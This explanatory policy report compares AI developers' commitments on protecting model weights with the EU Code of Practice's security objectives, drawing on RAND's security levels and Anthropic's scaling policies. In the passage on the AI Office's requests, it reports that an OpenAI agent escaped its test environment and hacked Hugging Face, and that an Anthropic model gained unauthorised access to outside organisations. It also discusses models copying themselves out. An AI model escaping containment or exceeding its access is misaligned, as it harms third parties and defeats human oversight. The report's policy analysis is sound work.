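# How AI developers' commitments to protect model weights compare with the EU Code of Practice's security objectives

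## What the EU Code requires for the security of model weights

The weights of an AI model, which EU texts call its parameters, are the numbers learned during training. They contain almost everything the developer paid for in the training run. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement, for any purpose and for as long as they like.

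Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Many of their safety measures depend on this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists some typical safeguards: filtering the model's inputs and outputs, opening access first to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. This text (the Code) is the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary EU rulebook that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 for companies that build general-purpose models.

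Filters, user vetting, usage monitoring and account bans depend on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. Trained refusals are in the weights, so a stolen copy retains them, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further until the refusals fade. The developer also cannot patch or recall a stolen copy.

For this reason, the Code counts vulnerability to theft among the sources of "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories must always consider four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Weak security can undo a developer's efforts to reduce any of these risks.

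Companies set out their approach to these risks in a safety framework, which describes how they assess severe risks from their models and which protections they will apply. Several frontier developers published one before the Code existed. Commitment 1 of the Code requires signatories to have a framework that defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and describes at a high level which safety and security protections each tier calls for. Signatories must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, within five business days after the framework is confirmed.

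### From Article 55(1) to Appendix 4

The legal duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, Article 55(1) requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code specifies what counts as adequate, which the Act leaves open.

Commitment 6 repeats the Act's wording and adds a test. Protection must be good enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are "acceptable" by criteria that the signatory has itself set out and justified in its framework. Under Measure 6.1, the signatory writes a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its security is meant to stop. Under Measure 6.2, it puts in place the protections that meet this goal, "including" those listed in Appendix 4. On a natural reading,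 "including" means that a developer cannot avoid the listed protections by naming only weak attackers in its goal. It may, however, phase the protections in as a model's capabilities grow.

Article 55(1) of the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can point to their adherence to the Code when the AI Office asks how they meet Article 55(1), while other companies must show compliance in some other way. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however, according to the Code's opening lines.

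### Who is bound, and what the AI Office can do

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it. Security measures written for a few very rich companies would be poorly suited to a large number of smaller providers.

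The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Signing means little by itself here, because the chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, and many of the 21 do not build any.

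Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers: the AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Anyone may file a complaint, and people who work with a provider can report breaches through a confidential whistleblowing tool.

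The AI Omnibus, a late package of amendments to the Act, did not change the start date for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It moved the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028.

The AI Office used its powers within the month, and the security of weights was among the first subjects it raised. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests for information in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission wanted to know whether the laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they stop humans or an AI from stealing the model. She did not say which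 companies had received the requests. The companies must answer. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer.

The Commission's interest grew after two incidents in the summer, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 25 November the Commission itself named the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it had asked them about every instance of a model breaching containment,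 whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices. Nobody has reported that weights left the companies in these incidents, but the Code treats a model that copies itself out as a kind of insider threat, so the questions fall partly within Commitment 6.

So far the Commission has made public only requests for information, not fines or recalls. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this remark new in connection with specific incidents. A recall would not affect copies that have already been stolen.

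The Act's research exemption and the AI Office's small safety staff may limit enforcement. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. If they are right, the AI Office would have less legal authority over the weights of a model that is not yet on the market, even though Commitment 6 covers the "entire model lifecycle". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number of staff working on AI safety at 40. The Code's chairs had backed a proposal for 100 in the safety unit alone.

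### How long protection lasts, and which models are exempt

A signatory must protect a model's weights until they are published for download or securely deleted. A company that retires a model but keeps the weights must therefore continue to protect them. Developers that publish their weights, as Meta and Mistral have often done, are also covered, but only between training and publication. The Code does not specify who must publish the weights. A leak that put them on a public site would seem to end the duty too, since there would be nothing left to protect.

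Commitment 6 has one exemption, for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A thief gains nothing dangerous by stealing a model worse than one anyone can already download. The rule is harder to apply than to understand, as an invented case shows. Suppose a developer, Alder, keeps two models on its own servers, while two other models, Commons and Meadow, are open to download. All four have taken the same tests, scored out of 100.

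| Model | Weights | Biology | Cyber-attack | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | Open | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Meadow | Open | 40 | 75 | 50 |
| Alder Mini | Closed | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Alder Pro | Closed | 45 | 70 | 60 |

Alder Mini is exempt. Commons beats it on every test, and one such model is all the rule needs.

Alder Pro is the difficult case because the answer depends on what "inferior" means. If it means worse overall, Alder need not apply Commitment 6 to the model, which averages about 58 against about 62 for Commons. If it means worse in every respect that bears on systemic risk, Alder Pro stays covered, because it scores ten points higher than Commons at cyber-attack, a capability a criminal might want to steal. The second reading seems better. Under a recital of the Code, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic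 risk, and an average can hide the one capability that creates the risk.

Meadow beats Alder Pro at cyber-attack, so between them the two open models outperform Alder Pro on all three tests. But neither does so alone, and the rule refers to at least one model, not to the open models taken together. On a strict reading, Alder must therefore keep protecting Alder Pro's weights, even though they would give a thief little beyond what Commons and Meadow already offer, except perhaps the convenience of having all the capabilities in one model.

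The Code is more exact about when a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which reduces some other duties. The signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible error, and must allow a margin for uncertainty. Commitment 6 has no such test and no procedure for claiming its exemption. The exemption also depends on which other models have been released. If someone releases an open model that scores 80 on every benchmark, Alder Pro becomes exempt on either reading, even though it has not changed.

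### The 25 objectives of Appendix 4

Appendix 4 has five groups of objectives. Each objective specifies a result and is paired with a listed measure that a signatory should normally use to achieve it.

| Group | Objectives | One objective, with its listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | Reduce the risk of social engineering: filter email for phishing |
| 4.2 Protection of unreleased parameters | 6 | Account for all stored copies: keep a secure registry of devices and locations |
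| 4.3 Hardening of interfaces to parameters | 4 | Reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts: limit how many people have non-hardened access |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Make staff aware of the risk: train them to recognise and report it |
| 4.5 Security assurance | 7 | Make it easier to report security problems: offer outsiders secure channels |

In light of Commitment 6, "unreleased" weights must mean weights that nobody has published for download. A commercial model's weights are therefore unreleased even if millions of people use the model, as long as they reach it only through the developer's servers.

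The first group of requirements covers ordinary corporate security. Signatories must filter email, prevent unauthorised access to their networks (including through multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and a separate guest network), have policies on removable media such as USB sticks, and install software updates regularly. The Code includes these measures because an attacker who wants the weights will often start with an employee's laptop.

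The objectives differ in strictness. Seven of the 25 call for "prevention", and five of these are in group 4.2, which covers the weights themselves. Eight call only for "reduction" of a risk, and most of the rest concern checking, detecting and responding. Five of the listed measures, including encryption of stored weights and outside security reviews, are qualified by "as appropriate", which gives the developer some room to decide how far to go.

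A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because its organisation or infrastructure works differently. The third objective in group 4.1, for example, is to reduce the risk of malware infection and malicious use of portable devices, and the listed measure is a policy on removable media. A developer might have no such policy but issue every employee a machine that cannot read external storage. This substitute plainly reduces the risk, probably more than a policy that relies on people obeying it. But technicians in the developer's data centres may need to plug in diagnostic equipment, and if their machines still accept it, the substitute does not protect the place where the weights are. The developer would have to close that gap, perhaps with a short list of approved devices that never leave the building. It must also justify the swap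 to the AI Office in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and protections that it submits before launch.

By the same reasoning, an objective that calls for prevention is harder to meet, because an alarm that goes off after someone has copied the weights may reduce the damage but does not prevent the copying.

### The companies and the four grades

This report compares eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the protection of model weights. Meta has not signed any of the Code, so it published whatever it has said about protecting weights for other reasons. Article 55(1) of the AI Act still applies to Meta if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

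Four grades describe how a company's public commitments compare with an objective, illustrated here with the registry of copies in group 4.2. A **match** is a checkable commitment to the objective, such as a promise to record every device and location where the company stores the weights of its frontier models. The grade is **partial** if the promise covers only models above a certain risk tier, or only the company's own data centres and not those it rents. A promise to "manage model assets responsibly" is **vague** because it states an aim without a way to check it. A company that has published nothing on the point is **silent**. Because the Code allows substitutes, a company can also earn a match with a measure other than the one listed.

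The grades measure what a company has told the public, so silence does not show that a measure is absent. A company may keep a perfect registry and never mention it, and has a decent reason not to, since a detailed account of its defences would help attackers. The Code requires only a high-level description of protections in a framework, while the full list goes to the AI Office in the Model Report, under the Act's confidentiality rules. It is also possible that a company with a match has not started the measure.

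## Graded security levels and their place in the Code

Under the Code, a signatory names the attackers it defends against, but the Code has no scale for comparing these commitments across companies. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published such a scale in 2024. Two drafts of the Code used it to set a required level of security. The final text mentions it once, as an example of guidance.

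### How RAND built its scale

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) studied what it would take to stop different kinds of attacker from stealing a model's weights. They interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies and most of the rest from national security agencies and the security industry.

The security levels are based on a scale of attackers' "operational capacity", which combines their funding, expertise, number of people, infrastructure and any access they already have. The scale has five classes, OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the classes below it can. An OC5 operation is comparable to about 1,000 specialists, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency might run a routine operation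 at OC4 and a top-priority one at OC5.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways an attacker could get at the weights, in nine groups. They range from exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password to training a spy to apply for a job at the company or staging an armed break-in. The vast majority have already been used somewhere. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

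The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. The scores are a rough blend of opinions, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Each defence was first assigned to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them are needed only at the top two levels. The lists were adjusted after further rounds of consultation.

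The result is five security levels, one for each class of attacker.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making little effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
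| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the few targets they care about most |

SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats, which Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks for a system secured only to SL2.

No level guarantees complete safety. An SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop only most of them. The experts' scores also apply to a single operation, and a valuable target attracts many. If a defence stops 95% of attempts by criminal groups, and 20 groups each try once independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

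### The goal and the benchmark

"SL3" can refer to a goal or a benchmark. The goal is that crime syndicates and insiders will probably fail to steal the weights. The benchmark is a list of measures that Nevo and colleagues estimate to be the minimum for reaching that goal. They offer such lists for information and say that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

A company can have the measures listed for a security level without the protection they are meant to provide, or the protection without all the measures. For example, the SL3 list requires two people to approve every update to sensitive code. If colleagues approve each other's changes without reading them, the company meets the requirement but gets little of the protection. The list also includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. Many experts think decoys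 do not work, and a company could probably leave them out and still stop the same attackers.

A regulator can check a list of security measures more easily than a security goal. An inspector can go through the list in a few days, but checking the goal requires judging whether a criminal group would fail to steal the model weights, which takes skilled people and, preferably, a simulated attack.

These are some of the main measures at the two levels that matter most for the Code. Each level also includes everything below it.

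| Subject | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central locations, on machines with no less sensitive use | Physically separate systems, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| Access | Only through software that makes copying difficult | Specialised hardware on every outside connection |
| Weights in use | Close monitoring of every sensitive interaction | Confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs |
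| Staff | Background checks for everyone, and an insider threat programme | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors |
| Testing | Simulated attacks by an elite outside team | Repeated attempts to smuggle the weights out |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four |

Each independent layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack the layers separately and count the whole system as failed if any one of them fails. The test is this strict because at SL3 a developer has to assume that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as an employee's account or a software flaw that nobody else knows about.

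SL3 is expensive but uses familiar methods. It requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a company with 3,000 employees would need 150. SL4 changes how the company works, because at critical points it can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware. Nevo and colleagues suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolated storage that SL4 requires.

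No one could reach SL5 in 2024. It requires a completely isolated network for all weights not in production use, eight independent security layers and equipment that did not yet exist, and companies were expected to need help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for SL5 buildings that run trained models. The design divides the system into strict compartments, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proof that the links between compartments behave as intended. It also limits connectivity and uses software that operators cannot readily change. Researchers who train and modify models every day would find these restrictions hard to work with, so the design solves only part of the problem of protecting weights.

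### Three versions of the commitment

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was the first version to set a security level. Respondents to the first draft had asked for more concrete measures, so the drafters specified SL3. They wrote that they believed this level was appropriate and that they expected feedback on it. The requirement changed in each of the next two versions.

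| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level | In line with the SL3 benchmark | At least the SL3 goal "or equivalent" | A Security Goal that the signatory defines |
| Outside attackers | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries | Non-state threats and other expected attackers |
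| Insiders | Included | Included, whether humans or AI systems | Included, with models covered in Appendix 4 |
| Higher levels | Encouraged if the company expects attacks by states | A commitment to achieve higher goals, as the detailed measures specify | Not mentioned |
| Protected assets | Weights and associated assets | Weights and associated assets | Models and their physical infrastructure |

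The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made a small but important change to the second draft's wording. The second draft used the word "benchmark", which pointed signatories to RAND's list of measures. The third used "goal", which pointed them to the attackers they had to stop, and its phrase "or equivalent" let them use another scale. Signatories now had more flexibility in how they met the requirement, but all of them still had to be able to stop well-resourced criminals.

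The final text has no such minimum. Measure 6.1 requires the Security Goal to cover non-state external threats and insiders, and to take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. It drops the word "well-resourced", so non-state external threats include both a teenager with downloaded hacking tools and a professional ransomware gang.

A company with a dangerous model could not easily defend a security goal that named only the teenager as a threat. Commitment 6 still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a recital in the European Commission's final text adds that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. But the AI Office would have to argue this separately for each company and model, whereas under the third draft it could have pointed to SL3.

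The Code now names RAND only in Measure 7.3, which covers the contents of the Model Report. The signatory must explain how its security measures meet its Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". The AI Office may well receive reports that refer to SL3 or SL4, but the Code does not specify which level is sufficient.

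The second draft also proposed numerical targets, under which the listed security controls should cover 100% of the copies of unreleased weights and 100% of the interfaces through which anyone could reach them. The third draft dropped such targets throughout the Code, and the drafters said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The loss for security is probably modest, because a 100% target adds little to a rule that already applies to every copy, although it would have obliged companies to count the copies.

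The second draft also tied its measures to named technical standards, many of them from NIST, the US standards agency. For some measures it cited individual numbered controls that an auditor can check a company against, such as the one on simulated attacks by outsiders in NIST's catalogue 800-53. Measure 7.3 of the final text refers only to "relevant international standards", so each signatory chooses which ones to apply.

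The European Commission's final version strengthens some of the second draft's security measures and weakens others. The second draft called for regular checks on who may access the weights, and the final version sets a minimum frequency of every six months. The final version also adds integrity tests for staff and calls for sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep a model from copying itself out. But it drops the rule that weights must sit on dedicated machines. The second draft also called for "frequent" security reviews by an accredited third party, while the final version makes outside reviews an objective only "if internal expertise is inadequate".

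The drafters have not explained publicly why they dropped the fixed level. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but not RAND's levels.

### The effect on a company's framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written sample frameworks that developers can copy and adapt. It wrote one for the third draft of the Code and another for the final version, so comparing them shows how the change affects a policy that follows the text closely.

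In the earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an imaginary company commits to "at least" the SL3 goal for all the models the framework covers. The framework names the same technical standards as the second draft and extends protection to algorithmic insights and other associated assets. The company also promises to meet SL4 when it reasonably foresees attacks by OC4 operations.

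The summary in the August 2025 version no longer includes the general SL3 commitment. It now requires security measures to be "robust" and "designed to protect against threat actors". A company that published only this sentence would be graded vague on the four-grade scale used here, because any security measure protects against some threat actor. The summary also includes the Code's exemption for models inferior to an open model.

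In the later sample, METR keeps SL3 in the example risk tiers for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research. SL3 was a commitment that followed from the Code in April, but by August it had become a suggestion. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers or their protections, and that developers are free to choose others.

The tier for automated AI research changed most. The earlier version requires "SL4+" before the company develops a model that can substantially automate AI research, and states that measures at that level do not exist yet. The later version requires SL3 "or higher". The final Code may not have caused this change, because METR also redefined the tier. The tier now begins when a model can either complete machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate, or more than double researchers' speed.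 The required security level may be lower because the tier now begins at an earlier threshold.

These samples show what a conscientious drafter may write, not what any company has promised. A developer can still include SL3 in its framework. The next section covers which companies have done so.

### Should the Code set a minimum?

The main objections to a fixed level appear in RAND's own work, which drew heavily on people inside AI companies. The first is that it could disrupt developers' work. The SL3 benchmark forbids even authorised staff to read the weights directly, except on an isolated network. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that many current practices break this rule, including the use of popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside. Some of that study is safety research, which a strict rule could slow down.

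Experts also disagree about what each level needs. Some of those interviewed wanted the SL3 list to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A regulator that wrote one side's answer into a rule would be deciding a question that the experts had not resolved.

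Lists also go out of date. The experts' scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and the paper warned that some would change substantially. AI may already have changed them. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face suggests that a small group with a strong model could now attempt attacks that once needed a larger team. If so, a company that had completed the 2024 list for SL3 might no longer be able to stop the attackers the list was written for.

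In the Code's second draft, the drafters preferred to require outcomes rather than fix a set of safety measures, such as filters and refusals, because the set might become outdated or even counterproductive. Yet they tied security to a benchmark in the same draft, perhaps because security is an older field with more measures that people know to work.

The best argument for a minimum security requirement is that a stolen model could harm people who have no say in the company's security budget, so the company has too little reason to spend. Nevo and colleagues observe that companies left to set their own security requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough. Those differences would be reasonable if each company risked only its own money.

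Competition discourages strong security, because it slows research and a developer that skimps on it can move faster. Thieves need to steal a model from only one company, so if four developers have equally capable models and three can stop criminal gangs, the gangs will go after the fourth. A common minimum level of security keeps careful developers from losing ground to those that skimp, and makes the least careful one improve.

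A minimum also gives the regulator something to enforce. RAND studied what gets companies in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to follow security standards, and identified four necessary elements: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The Code and the AI Act provide some version of all four. But each signatory sets much of its own security requirement, so the AI Office may end up verifying that a company has met a low target.

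The objections are stronger against a benchmark than against a goal. The third draft would have let a company that had to stop crime syndicates choose its own methods, keep its research software if it found another way to protect the weights, and change its defences as attackers improved. It would not have settled how to check that a company had reached the goal. SL3 may also be more than some of the weaker models above the Act's computing threshold need, though the draft would have exempted some of those because they were inferior to an open model. On balance, the third draft seems to have had the better rule, and the Commission could restore it without bringing back RAND's list.

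### Algorithmic insights

The drafts also covered "associated assets". The third draft defined these as any information critical to training the model, such as training data, training code and algorithmic insights (the techniques and design knowledge that make models better). Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 in the final text do not mention associated assets.

Algorithmic insights, such as a new training technique, are harder to protect than model weights. The weights of a frontier model can fill a terabyte or more, and few people need to copy them, whereas an insight may fit in a short conversation or on a screen that a visitor glimpses. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the earlier report's method to this problem. It lists 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine groups, and proposes five "insight security levels" for the same five classes of attacker. Like the levels for weights,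 they describe the protection an insight would probably need against a given attacker, but do not specify which insights deserve it.

The legal argument for leaving insights out of the Code is that Article 55(1) covers only the model and its physical infrastructure, and a training technique is neither. The practical argument is that researchers have to discuss their techniques to do their work, and restricting what teams can share with each other would slow them down.

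Leaving the insights out still creates a gap. A criminal group without a data centre could run stolen weights on rented hardware but can do little with stolen insights. A state or rival company with plenty of computing power, however, could use the insights to train its own model without the original developer's safeguards. RAND notes that insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so measures that lock down the weights may not protect them. Some Appendix 4 measures, such as strong passwords and phishing filters, help because they protect the whole corporate network, but the registry of copies, the encryption and the limits on access apply only to the weights.

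### Would Appendix 4 amount to SL3?

Although the final Code no longer requires SL3, much of RAND's list is still in Appendix 4. Both include multi-factor authentication, a separate guest network, 256-bit encryption, bug bounties, training against insider threats and a team that responds to incidents. Both also call for "zero trust architecture", in which the network keeps checking users and devices even after they have logged in. They differ mostly in how far a company must take each measure.

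| Subject | Appendix 4 | RAND's list up to SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Regular | Critical ones within, for example, two days on personal devices and seven on production systems |
| Copies of the weights | Record every device and location | Keep them in a few central places; staff cannot make extra copies |
| Direct access to the weights | Limit the number of people | Only on an isolated network, for at most 50 people |
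| Background checks | Staff and contractors who have or might gain access | All employees, with new screening every six months for those with access |
| Simulated attacks | Frequent, "as appropriate" | An elite outside team that receives the code and employee credentials |
| Software that reaches the weights | Security review of the interfaces | Also approval of every sensitive update by at least two people |
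| Suppliers | Background checks on contractors with access | Security to match the developer's own |
| Independent layers of defence | No measure | Two |

Appendix 4 goes further than SL3 in a few places. Confidential computing and integrity tests for staff first appear in RAND's list at SL4, although the Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". Sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out and checks for tampering with training data have no counterpart in the SL3 list. RAND's report is about theft of weights and does not cover sabotage.

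A company that did everything in Appendix 4 and nothing more would therefore not meet the SL3 benchmark. It might still meet the SL3 goal, but the last two rows of the table are reasons to doubt it. Nevo and colleagues treat layered defence as a foundation of SL3 and warn that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

The example of Alder, the invented developer from the previous section, shows why. Suppose a criminal group breaks into a small firm whose monitoring software runs on Alder's servers, and hides malicious code in the next update. Because Alder follows Appendix 4, it installs updates regularly, including this one. Its intrusion detection may flag unusual activity, and its limits on output may slow the thieves down. But Appendix 4, unlike the SL3 list, does not call for Alder to check the supplier's security or to build a second layer of defence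 that would hold once the attackers were past the first.

Whether the Code requires Alder to close this gap depends on its Security Goal. If Alder has named organised criminal groups, it has to add whatever is needed to stop them, and they are known to attack through suppliers. If it has named only opportunistic hackers and dishonest employees, Appendix 4 may be enough, unless the AI Office can show that the remaining risk is unacceptable.

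## Which attackers companies say they defend against

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory's Security Goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its weights must therefore include that service, even though the Code does not name states.

The AI Office can see a company's full security goal, but everyone else has to rely on what the company publishes, usually in its safety framework. To judge what the company publishes, an outsider needs to know which attackers it tries to stop, which it leaves out, and how capable a model must be before the protection applies.

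### Anthropic's list of attackers in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the Code appeared, sorted the company's protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a security standard for protecting the weights and a deployment standard for how people could use the model. The ASLs are Anthropic's own scale, but their numbers roughly parallel RAND's. ASL-2, the baseline for every model, called for security that could stop most opportunistic attackers, much like SL2.

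Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic aimed to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees, except those who had or could request access to the systems that process weights. It also aimed to stop state-sponsored hackers, but only in broad campaigns that used no new methods of attack. It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

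A model needed this protection if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it thought they would gain little. It reasoned that a state with its own weapons experts does not need a model that can guide a science graduate, and it planned further tests to confirm this. The reasoning is sound for weapons development but weaker for large-scale cyber-attacks, which the Code also requires signatories to consider, because a state's hackers could use a strong model immediately. A state could also pass the weights on or have them stolen, and they might then reach the criminals and terrorists on Anthropic's list.

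Version 2.2 had no separate threshold for cyber-attack capability. Anthropic listed it as a capability to study and promised to test for it, but did not tie it to a security level, so a model that was excellent at hacking but poor at biology could have stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic did not claim to meet any RAND security level, although it listed RAND's report among the guidance it would follow where appropriate. The attackers it said it would defend against are close to those in RAND's SL3 goal, apart from the exception for insiders with access to weights. Anthropic also expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security and related work, which is similar to the staffing for SL3.

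Before declaring that it met the standard, Anthropic had to work out how thieves might reach the weights, align its controls with industry standards, plan audits that included attacks by outside experts, and document that the same protection applied on partners' servers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

If a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had it, the policy allowed interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If Anthropic could not take such measures, it would delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place, so a failure to protect against the listed attackers would have held up its main business.

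Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard in place before it was sure that a model had crossed the threshold. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did so because it expected that its next models might require the standard, although its most recent model at the time did not. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under the standard, in May 2025.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

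Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Four updates followed, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

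| What a model can do | Version 2.2: required of Anthropic | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4: recommended to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 security | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make new or better weapons | ASL-4 security, as Anthropic expected | At least ASL-3 protections, for more uses of the model | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
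| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against states | Security research, close monitoring of AI development, outside review | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

The thresholds in each row are similar but not identical. For example, Version 3.4 covers chemical and biological weapons but no longer covers radiological or nuclear ones.

In the first row, Anthropic's own plan is stricter than its recommendation, because the ASL-3 standard was written to defend against organised criminals as well as opportunists. In the other two rows, the recommendation is stricter than the plan. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to protect the models in those rows against states, but version 3.4 recommends this to everyone without requiring it of Anthropic.

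Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also omits the list of attackers, and none of the changes Anthropic has logged since then restores it. The nearest equivalent is in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate page of goals that the policy now requires. There Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 used the same phrase but then listed the attackers it meant.

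In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it cannot assure a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. This caution is reasonable because attackers adapt, but a company can name the attackers it is trying to stop without guaranteeing success. In its advice to the industry, Anthropic names individuals and small teams at the first threshold and the most capable states at the last.

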